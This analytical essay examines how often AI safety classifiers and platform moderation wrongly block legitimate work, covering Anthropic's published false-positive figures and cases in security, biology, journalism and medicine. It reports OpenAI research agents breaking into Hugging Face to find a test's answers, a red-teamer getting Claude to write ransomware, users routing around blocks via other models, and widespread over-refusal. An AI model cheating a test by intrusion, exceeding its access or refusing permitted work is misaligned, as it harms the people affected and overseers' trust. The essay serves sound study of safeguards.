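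It is also unclear how much detection Anthropic gave up, if any. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but published no catch rate. The diagram in its post shows the boundary moving to the right, which would also happen if Anthropic simply raised the threshold and let more misuse through. A classifier that better distinguishes benign from dual-use requests can allow more benign ones without missing more misuse. Anthropic says its classifier has improved in this way, and the retraining makes that plausible, but the 85% alone is not evidence of it.

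### Fewer interventions or fewer mistakes?

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced that its newest cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Later in the same post, Anthropic says users of Claude Code can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different claims, because an intervention can be correct.

Part of the drop came from a rule change: Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. This helps people who secure software, but it would have reduced interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to an Opus model. A penetration tester whose interventions all came from exploit work might see no improvement.

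The comparison is with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter ones from July. If so, some of the 60% only reverses the increase Anthropic caused then. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, which suggests some improvement since June. It also says that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks, and that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

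In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic expects that model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. This figure is separate from the 85% for biology. According to the Opus 5 system card, the two models have matching safeguards, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities. If that were the only difference, such searches would account for about 85% of Fable 5's cyber interventions. But allowing them on Fable 5.1 contributed to a fall of only 60%. The wider margin could explain the gap, as could differences in who uses each model and how Anthropic counted.

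If both percentages used the same baseline, there would be 40 interventions on Fable 5.1 and 15 on Opus 5 for every 100 on Fable 5. A security researcher might then get more done with Opus 5, even though it is the weaker model.

Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much work the safeguards prevent. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The gap of about five points remained even though Opus 4.8 took over Fable 5.1's cybersecurity tasks when the safeguards intervened. Some of the gap may be random variation, and benchmark tasks differ from a typical day's work. But completed work is closer to what a professional cares about than the number of interventions.

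### Production figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's earlier research on classifiers includes refusal rates for ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers a prototype that prioritized resisting attacks over almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved method reduced the rate to about 1.74% under the same kind of constitution. A third system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

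In its public summary, Anthropic understates this last increase by noting that it was not statistically significant. The classifiers can add refusals but can't remove any, so if the researchers ran the same conversations with and without them, the increase means the classifiers stopped about 19 extra conversations. With a sample of this size, the true rate of extra refusals is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

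The rates in the same paper are much higher for chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On exam questions known to be harmless, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of tests, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. The GPQA rate is probably the closest of Anthropic's published figures to a rate for specialist work, and it is almost 70 times the increase on ordinary traffic.

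The 26.05% figure is out of date, and it comes from exam questions, which differ from the work chemists do. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. They think the errors occurred mainly because the classifiers did not understand difficult chemistry. Classifiers that understand it better could help chemists whose work is plainly harmless, but that understanding would not reveal who is asking.

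Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor system's 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier ran on real traffic without affecting users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the measured rate covers all queries, and the researchers do not report checking which of the flagged ones were harmless. Because harmless queries make up nearly all traffic, the share of them wrongly flagged can't be much above 0.05%, which makes the figure an approximate upper limit for the average user.

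The company summary also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The older figure is for conversations and a classifier limited to chemical weapons, while the newer one is for queries and a classifier that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a closer comparison in the paper, a version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they were easier to break and cost more to run.

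Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests at a higher rate, but they gave no numbers. In the final system, the probe's score makes up slightly more than half of the combined score for any exchange that reaches the second stage. The average error rate could therefore have fallen while scientists' share of the errors grew.

### Why there is no rate for a profession

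The table sets out what the main figures measure.

| Figure | Unit | Denominator or baseline | Who decided what was benign | Evidence on missed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch: under 5% | Session | All sessions | Nobody; every trigger counts | Jailbreak tests |
| August biology update: about 85% lower | Fallback | Launch safeguards | Anthropic, in the September description | No catch rate |
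| Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards: about 60% lower | Intervention per Claude Code session | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards | Anthropic, after loosening its rules | Jailbreak tests |
| Opus 5 cyber safeguards: about 85% lower | Intervention | Fable 5's safeguards | Nobody; every intervention counts | None with the figure |
| 2025 classifiers: 0.38 points higher | Conversation | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Nobody; every extra refusal counts | 95% of test jailbreaks blocked |
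| 2026 classifiers: 0.05% | Query | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Nobody; every flag counts | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Jailbreak tests like this measure how well the safeguards resist people who are trying to break them, not the share of real misuse that gets through unnoticed. That share is hard for any company to measure because it doesn't know what it missed.

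An error rate for penetration testers would be the share of their legitimate requests that a classifier blocked. To calculate it, Anthropic would have to know which users are penetration testers and have someone judge whether their requests were legitimate. The figures in the table don't separate users by occupation. They also aren't broken down by individual user, so they can't show whether the same few people are blocked repeatedly.

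Anthropic also says that Fable 5 and 5.1 can help with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates", and it advises against using the models for professional biology. Professionals who follow this advice and go elsewhere no longer generate fallbacks, so a rate based on live traffic can fall without any improvement in the classifier. Developers on Anthropic's platform have to turn fallbacks on themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops without a fallback, and a count of fallbacks alone would miss it.

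The error rate that Kramár and colleagues at Google report for harmless security requests is closer to a rate for security work than any figure in the table. But it comes from test data, so it doesn't show how often Gemini's users are interrupted.

For OpenAI, the figure would depend heavily on which stage of the system someone counted. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first stage of its biology filter, which determines only whether content is "related to biology". A count of first-stage flags would include students asking about biology homework, while a count of final blocks could be very small. A count of the cyber requests that OpenAI rerouted in Codex would have measured how often users got the older model, but not how often the rerouting was justified.

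Anthropic may soon find it harder to measure errors among the professionals it blocks most. When it launched Fable 5, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It is now phasing in an arrangement under which customers store this data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This benefits a hospital's patients or a security company's clients, but Anthropic may learn about a wrongful block only if the customer reports it.

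## Case reports from security and biology

Individual accounts can show how a block affects someone's work, which averages over all traffic don't. They describe what the person was doing, what stopped them and what they did next. They can't show how often blocks disrupt work, since people who have no trouble rarely write about it.

### The Hugging Face lockout

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents used a malicious dataset to make the company's software run their code, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later technical report, they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on the Saturday.

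Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. To work out what the agents had touched, the responders first sent the logs to frontier models through commercial interfaces, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs were full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel that controlled the attack, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The company wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

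The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Agents based on GLM 5.2 went through more than 17,000 logged events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the agents ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis didn't send any stolen credentials outside the company.

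The agents had encoded their traffic, so noze needed the analysis to find out which credentials had been taken and needed replacing. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in them, and the company found the rest after reproducing the encoding key. GLM 5.2 helped to decode the scheme.

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the blocked requests. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how much. Bianco's larger point is that Hugging Face could switch at short notice because hosting open-weight models is its business, while most security teams would have had to return to working by hand.

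The first disclosure did not name the models that failed. According to noze, the technical report of 27 July identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, whose guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. Anthropic lists incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign, so this looks like a false positive even under the company's narrow definition.

It was fairly predictable, though, because Fable 5 had returned about two weeks earlier with a stricter classifier. Anthropic said in a 30 June statement, quoted by The Stack, that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering its cyber classifiers, and logs full of working exploits can't look clearly safe, whoever sends them.

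Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to vet an open model and have it ready before an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went much further, saying he saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

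### Replies from the providers

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), one of the providers, announced that its own models had carried out the attack. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already revoked. So the lockout had not stopped Hugging Face from containing the damage.

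OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its verified-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and encouraged other defenders to apply, which helps with the next incident. Anthropic's looser September rules still exclude exploit writing, so they do not obviously help a responder whose evidence is exploits.

Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. This seems wrong as a general claim, because both OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for verified security professionals. But approval at Anthropic can take several days and the intrusion lasted four and a half days, so a responder who only applied after discovering the attack might not have heard back until it was over.

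### Smaller jobs, different failures

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on much less alarming material. In April 2026, Helton, a red-teamer, asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. Claude Code returned an error about "violative cyber content". The message suggested applying for verification, or switching to a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4 if the refusals continued.

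A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work but warned that some things, such as writing ransomware, would remain off limits. Helton then got Opus 4.7 to write ransomware anyway and published a screenshot. Within the same month, the safeguards had blocked Helton's question about configuration options but failed to block ransomware. This is one person's demonstration, and Helton doesn't say whether the ransomware would have worked, but it suggests that verification can remove false positives without making the remaining checks reliable.

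In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he still runs Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the guardrails on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. He therefore goes without whatever later models do better, a loss that is easy to overlook because nothing fails.

The developer who finished a security fix with an open-weight model in November 2026 had run into such blocks before. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he explains that when an exploit for software he uses becomes public, he needs to know whether someone could adapt it to attack his services. He writes that Claude won't help with this and points him to an older model that also tries to stop him.

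His two complaints need different remedies. Blocking a one-line fix to his own product was a mistake, and a better classifier should prevent such blocks. But Anthropic intends to block anyone it has not verified from adapting a published exploit. He knew about verification but objected to waiting several business days and showing identification to get permission to protect his own service. He instead used GLM 5.3, through a host in the EU, and with its help confirmed that the flaw was real, fixed it and checked that the fix worked.

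### Biologists and Fable 5

Mike Famulare is a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report he filed when Fable 5 was released in June 2026. He wrote that in Claude Code, the classifier switched him from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even if he only typed "Hello".

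The usual advice to blocked users is to reword the request, which could not help Famulare because his message was only a greeting. Stored memory or project files about infectious disease could have triggered the classifier, or there could have been a software fault. He also said the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 was silent, although Anthropic designed the system to show a notice. A scientist in that position could easily have spent days testing Opus 4.8 while believing it was Fable 5.

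Most of the other biology complaints that month were about the broad block Anthropic had intended. Silicon Canals pointed out that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is, and that the question went to a weaker model instead. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

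A small outside test by seconds0 supports the complainants. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of the virology questions, but there were too few questions in each subject to conclude that it treated schoolwork more strictly than virology.

The August update should have fixed most of this for elementary questions, but it is hard to tell from the published rules whether a statistical model of an epidemic counts as professional virology.

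### Why complaints don't add up to a rate

The Register put the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million. If one in 10,000 had a serious problem, 1,800 to 3,000 people would have reason to complain online. A burst of complaints is therefore compatible with a very low error rate for the average user and also with a very high one for virologists.

The people who post are also unusual. They could tell that a safeguard had caused the failure, they knew which other model to try, and most had a blog or a journalist they could contact. A hospital technician who gets the same error during an attack may give up on the tool. Published cases probably overrepresent people who found a workaround, which makes the typical block look less harmful than it is.

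Many of them also have a commercial interest in the issue. Hugging Face's business is built around open models, and Forlini notes that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against restricting them. Delangue told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Cisco, Suzu Labs and Noma Security all sell security products or services. These interests are a reason for caution about the recommendations, which tend to favour whatever the speaker's company offers, but they are not a good reason to doubt that the blocks happened. OpenAI confirms the attack, and says Hugging Face was already reconstructing it with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact.

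Researchers could estimate a refusal rate by surveying practitioners if they recruited people by occupation instead of appealing for complaints, and asked how many requests had succeeded as well as how many had failed. Few people could remember how many had succeeded. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse, and such records would be better evidence than survey answers, provided they also count successful requests.

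### Do blocks mainly hurt defenders?

Many of those complaining also argue that attackers can use models without safeguards, so the safeguards on hosted models mainly restrict defenders. Security leaders were worried about this before the Hugging Face break-in. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, dozens of them warned that the restrictions could weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

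Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives the fullest version of this argument. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it. They also gain more from AI, since skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation they want by traditional means. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can strip out their safety training and train them further for hacking. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies that run them watch for attackers. Saxe concludes that these companies should make their models' full cyber capabilities widely available, and should monitor for abuse and respond to it quickly instead of imposing blanket restrictions.

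This amounts to claiming that d in the blocking rule (the share of blocked attackers who succeed anyway with another model) is close to 1.

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence for this argument, though people often cite it as proof. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not know what model the attackers were using. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main one was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI never meant to release and no criminal could have downloaded. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but it is assessing its own product, and detecting an attack is not the same as stopping it. Still, the case illustrates the purpose of safeguards at least as well as it illustrates their drawbacks. WWT's *Stop Defending at the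 Refusal Boundary*, which argues that refusals do little against determined attackers, concedes that the attack shows why refusals exist.

The main reply to the asymmetry argument is that the best hosted models are months ahead of the open ones, so a block can still delay attackers. Saxe accepts the gap but thinks it is too small to matter. Whether the gap matters depends on how much changes in a few months, and for unskilled attackers a lot has changed recently. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. In RAND's earlier study, people had generally struggled even with AI assistance. If open models trail by a few months, though, they would have reached the April level by around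 the autumn, so blocking novices in April would have protected their potential victims for one summer.

Some evidence also suggests that d is high for skilled groups. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle, an AI security company, found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the widely used program Curl while the government was limiting access to the top models. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, argues that nothing in the Hugging Face attack was exclusive to the frontier labs' models, and stresses the importance of the software around a model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that nobody can now confine these capabilities to well-meaning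 users. But Aisle is a specialist company, so its success is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do with a downloaded model.

Bianco writes that after AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they host themselves. This supports the claim that attackers can switch, but it also suggests that they had preferred the companies' models, so the ban probably hindered them. Similarly, if attackers avoid closed models because companies watch for them there, the safeguards are part of the reason, and some attackers might return if the companies removed those safeguards. Saxe would keep the monitoring, which partly addresses this worry, but an attacker could still get useful help before being detected.

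Defenders can also switch if their employers let them. Hugging Face switched during an emergency, and a lone developer did so through a commercial host without owning special hardware.

The two sides are also partly talking about different tasks. When Hugging Face asked a model to decode commands that the attackers had already run, a correct answer would have given those attackers nothing new, and an open model was good enough for the job. Blocking that kind of work delays almost nobody except the defender. A few months' lead could matter for finding and chaining unknown flaws in a live system, as OpenAI's research model did. A classifier that reacts to exploit code in the input will tend to block both kinds of work.

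Even where a block delays attackers, most of the benefit comes from the flaws that defenders find and fix in the meantime. If the same block keeps defenders from using the best models, they will find fewer flaws before open models catch up.

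## Case reports from journalism, medicine and content moderation

Reporters, clinicians and content moderators seem to have published far fewer accounts of refusals by AI models than security researchers have. The best-documented errors in their fields come from social networks and cloud storage services, which were screening material automatically years before chatbots became popular.

### Evidence that disappeared from social media

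War crimes investigators need videos that platforms have good reasons to remove. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. A filter that removes execution videos would have removed that evidence.

Human Rights Watch's September 2020 report *Video Unavailable* gives an idea of how much such material disappears. In April 2020, the organisation checked the links to 5,396 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts and videos that it had cited in its own reports since 2007 to support allegations of abuse. It found that 619 links, or 11%, no longer worked.

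The platforms removed at most 11%, because the error messages rarely gave a reason and some users may have deleted their posts or made them private. The US-led coalition against ISIS, for example, once deleted its own video of an airstrike after a journalist asked about the strike. The coalition had called the target a car-bomb factory, but it was the homes of an Iraqi man and his brother.

Mnemonic, a non-profit that archives footage of conflicts, found similar or higher losses in June 2020:

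| Collection | Items | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch's links | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These counts have the same weakness. They would be more informative if compared with the figure for ordinary videos of the same age, since some of those also disappear.

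Facebook's numbers, which Human Rights Watch also reports, are better evidence of mistakes. In the first three months of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda". Users appealed 180,100 of the removals and won 22,900 appeals, about 13%. Facebook also restored 199,200 pieces that nobody had appealed, so appeals led to only about a tenth of the corrections. Anyone who estimated the error rate from appeals alone would have missed the rest.

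Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should quickly remove material that incites violence, but wants them to preserve what they remove and give investigators access through an independent archive. US law already requires something similar for child abuse images, which companies must take down, keep for 90 days and share with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Preservation reduces the harm from false positives without leaving more propaganda online. In 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at the journalism group Bellingcat, found an unusually clear YouTube video of an airstrike in Yemen. It was gone the next day, but Mnemonic happened to have a copy.

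### A father's photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco named Mark photographed his toddler's swollen groin to keep track of the problem. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, so his wife sent some to the doctor. Mark's phone had backed up the photographs to Google, which disabled his account two days after he took them.

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) reports that the photographs were flagged by an AI tool Google had built to recognise previously unknown abuse images. A human moderator would then have confirmed that they met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google locked Mark's account, searched it for more such material and reported the case to the national centre, as US law requires. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his location history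 and messages. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred", but had trouble reaching Mark, who had lost his email address and phone number along with his Google account. Mark appealed again and sent Google the police report, but Google rejected the appeal.

Cassio, a father in Houston whose paediatrician had asked for similar pictures, ran into the same problem one day after Mark did. The police cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he did not get his account back either.

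Human review, which people often propose as the remedy for false positives, failed here because nothing in Mark's photographs showed why he had taken them. The reporter, who saw the photographs, thought the decision to flag them understandable for that reason. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. It had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but a message from a nurse would have been much better evidence than the look of the skin.

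Google also cited a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably a family moment. Google found the video only because the first flag had led it to search his account. According to EFF, a digital rights organisation, Google employees looked through all of Mark's photos of family and friends. Many family archives probably contain something that looks bad to a stranger who is already suspicious, so the video was weaker evidence against him than Google seems to have thought.

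### What has changed since

In December 2022, Google began to let people explain the context when they appeal such bans, according to *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (Hill, 2022). Google still removes and reports the images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It disabled more than 270,000 accounts for CSAM violations in 2021, and more than that in the first half of 2022, according to excerpts from Hill's article quoted on Michael Tsai's blog (2023). The number disabled by mistake is unknown.

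Even after the change, neither father recovered his account, Hill later told Pixel Envy, a technology blog, although one got back some data that Google had given to the police. In a later case reported by the NZ Herald, a mother spent more than a month on failed appeals, then got her account back a day after a reporter asked about it. Google had no answer when asked how else someone could pursue a rejected appeal.

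404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the account of Mark Russo, a developer, after he unpacked a dataset called NudeNet in his Google Drive. He was building an app that detects nudity and wanted to test it on the dataset. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images, and over 250 academic works had used or cited it. Russo's account also ran the infrastructure for his apps, and Google rejected two appeals. He reported the dataset to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found more than 120 images of known victims in it. Google reinstated him only after 404 Media asked about the case, and conceded that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

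Google's detector correctly identified illegal images in Russo's files, but the mistake was about Russo himself. A more accurate image classifier would still have flagged him, though it might not have flagged the two fathers.

### Refusals by AI models

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI model refusing to help a reporter with extremist or abuse material. Such refusals may be rare, or reporters on deadline may try another model without publicizing the refusal.

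On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, even if other websites have it. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A reporter who asks how a gunman passed a background check will therefore not get more detail by explaining that she is a reporter. She can still ask how an attack affected a community and how to recognise warning signs.

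OpenAI has a reason to ignore explanations, since a would-be attacker who studies earlier attacks can also claim to be a journalist. The reporter may lose little if she has the court records. She would lose more if the limits also cover documents she uploads, such as a 400-page inquiry report she needs summarised, but it is unclear whether they do. Adults whom ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes for teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems until they prove their age.

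For moderators, there are a few more tests but hardly any case reports. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), researchers obtained toxicity ratings for comments from news sites by telling Claude and several open models to act as "a careful content moderator". Routine labelling is therefore possible, though these comments are probably milder than what many moderators handle.

Models have more trouble when they have to rewrite the text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models, some of them old, to turn hate speech into inoffensive language. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the time on one dataset and 32.5% on another. The researchers think this is because the second dataset names ethnic, religious and other groups much more often, though the datasets differ in other ways too. If they are right, a moderator would get the most refusals on attacks against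 protected groups, which are the posts that hate speech rules exist to catch. Chu and colleagues, who mostly worry about models that help too readily, also accept that a model could wrongly refuse to explain what a discriminatory term means.

The simplest test of quoting is to ask a model to repeat a text word for word. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did this repeatedly with texts on social issues. Some refusals were unrelated to the content, as when GPT-4.1 declined on the grounds that the text was too long. DeepSeek's interface often returned an "invalid request" error for correctly formatted requests. A newsroom programmer who saw only the error type might waste time looking for a bug.

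Less is known about clinicians than about the other groups. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that ChatGPT directs people who may be in distress to local crisis services. A doctor who asks about a fatal dose could plausibly get a helpline number, but OpenAI publishes no figures on how often this happens to professionals. Doctors may have described such episodes informally. The cases of the two fathers don't show what happens to clinicians, because the men were parents using a storage service. The health benchmarks don't show it either, because they mostly use questions that clinicians didn't write.

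### Suspensions and reports to the police

A refused question may delay a professional by a few minutes, but action against their account can do much more harm. OpenAI has described its procedure for violent content in some detail. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag content. Trained staff then read it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. A ban may cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

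In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

A crime novelist might spend three weeks working out, in the first person, how a stalker follows one woman home. A human reviewer would see the draft chapters and probably dismiss the flag, but an automatic system could end the chat before anyone looked. A psychiatrist might paste in a patient's threat against his brother and ask whether she has to warn the brother. The threat is credible and has an identifiable target, so the reviewer has to notice that the patient made it, not the psychiatrist. Similarly, if a reporter pastes in a gunman's manifesto, the reviewer has to notice that the reporter didn't write it. These examples are invented, and OpenAI has not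 said how often it bans or pauses users in such situations.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the rate was at most about one referral per million users that quarter. The rate for novelists and psychiatrists could be much higher. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing an error rate.

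Referrals to the police can have serious consequences. In one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as examples of useful referrals, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. The FBI passed this to the Brazilian authorities, who held him for 54 days and then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

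Nothing suggests that the farmer was writing fiction, and if the allegation is true the referral may have saved a child. But the lawyer's complaint matters for anyone who does write fiction. A novelist's prompts may look like a plan when read without the replies, which would consist of scenes and dialogue. If the police receive only the prompts, they lack the context that OpenAI's reviewers had.

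### Tumbler Ridge and the case for acting on weak signals

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so they banned the account without telling the police. After the authorities named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the first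 account to the police if it detected that account today.

So the detector worked, and people now criticise the decision that followed. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), OpenAI defended the higher threshold by saying that over-enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example if police arrive unannounced. That distress looks minor compared with eight deaths. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient" (DW, 2026).

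The case for acting on weak signals is strong here because a referral lets police visit the home and ask about guns. If the account is only blocked, the attacker can open a new one, as Van Rootselaar apparently did, or use another model. Waiting until someone types out a target and a date means missing attackers who never do so.

But people know about this account because of what its owner did later, and OpenAI has not said how many others looked equally worrying in June 2025. Suppose there were 1,000 such accounts, and one owner went on to kill eight people while the rest harmed no one. Referring them all to the police would lead to 999 needless inquiries. Many people would accept that if each inquiry were a careful conversation at the door. But if each of the 999 people spent 54 days in custody, the total would be about 148 years. The right threshold for a referral therefore depends partly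 on how the police respond, which OpenAI does not control and which varies by country. A visit in June 2025 also might not have prevented the attack the following February.

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. The suits rely on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). If courts accept that duty, companies will probably report more people on weaker evidence, because an unexpected police visit to a novelist is a much smaller legal risk to OpenAI than another Tumbler Ridge.

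### Why these professions are harder to recognise

A penetration tester can often show a contract or the rules of a bug bounty programme. Reporters in many countries need no licence, and a freelancer may have no employer to vouch for her. Novelists have no comparable evidence until they publish. Moderators may work for a contractor the AI company has never heard of. Clinicians have licences that a company could check, but a licence does not show whether a question about insulin overdoses concerns a patient or the doctor herself.

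The best evidence of a legitimate purpose is often confidential. Cassio cleared himself by showing a detective his messages with the paediatrician, which he could do because the patient was his own son. A doctor can't normally share a patient's notes to get a chatbot to answer, and a reporter who shows the messages that prove her purpose may identify her source.

Journalists, medical workers and content moderators submit threats and slurs that other people wrote. A moderator may submit thousands in a month, so a high flag count may only reflect her workload. An AI company also risks less by trusting her than by giving a stranger a working exploit, because she is only quoting what others have written.

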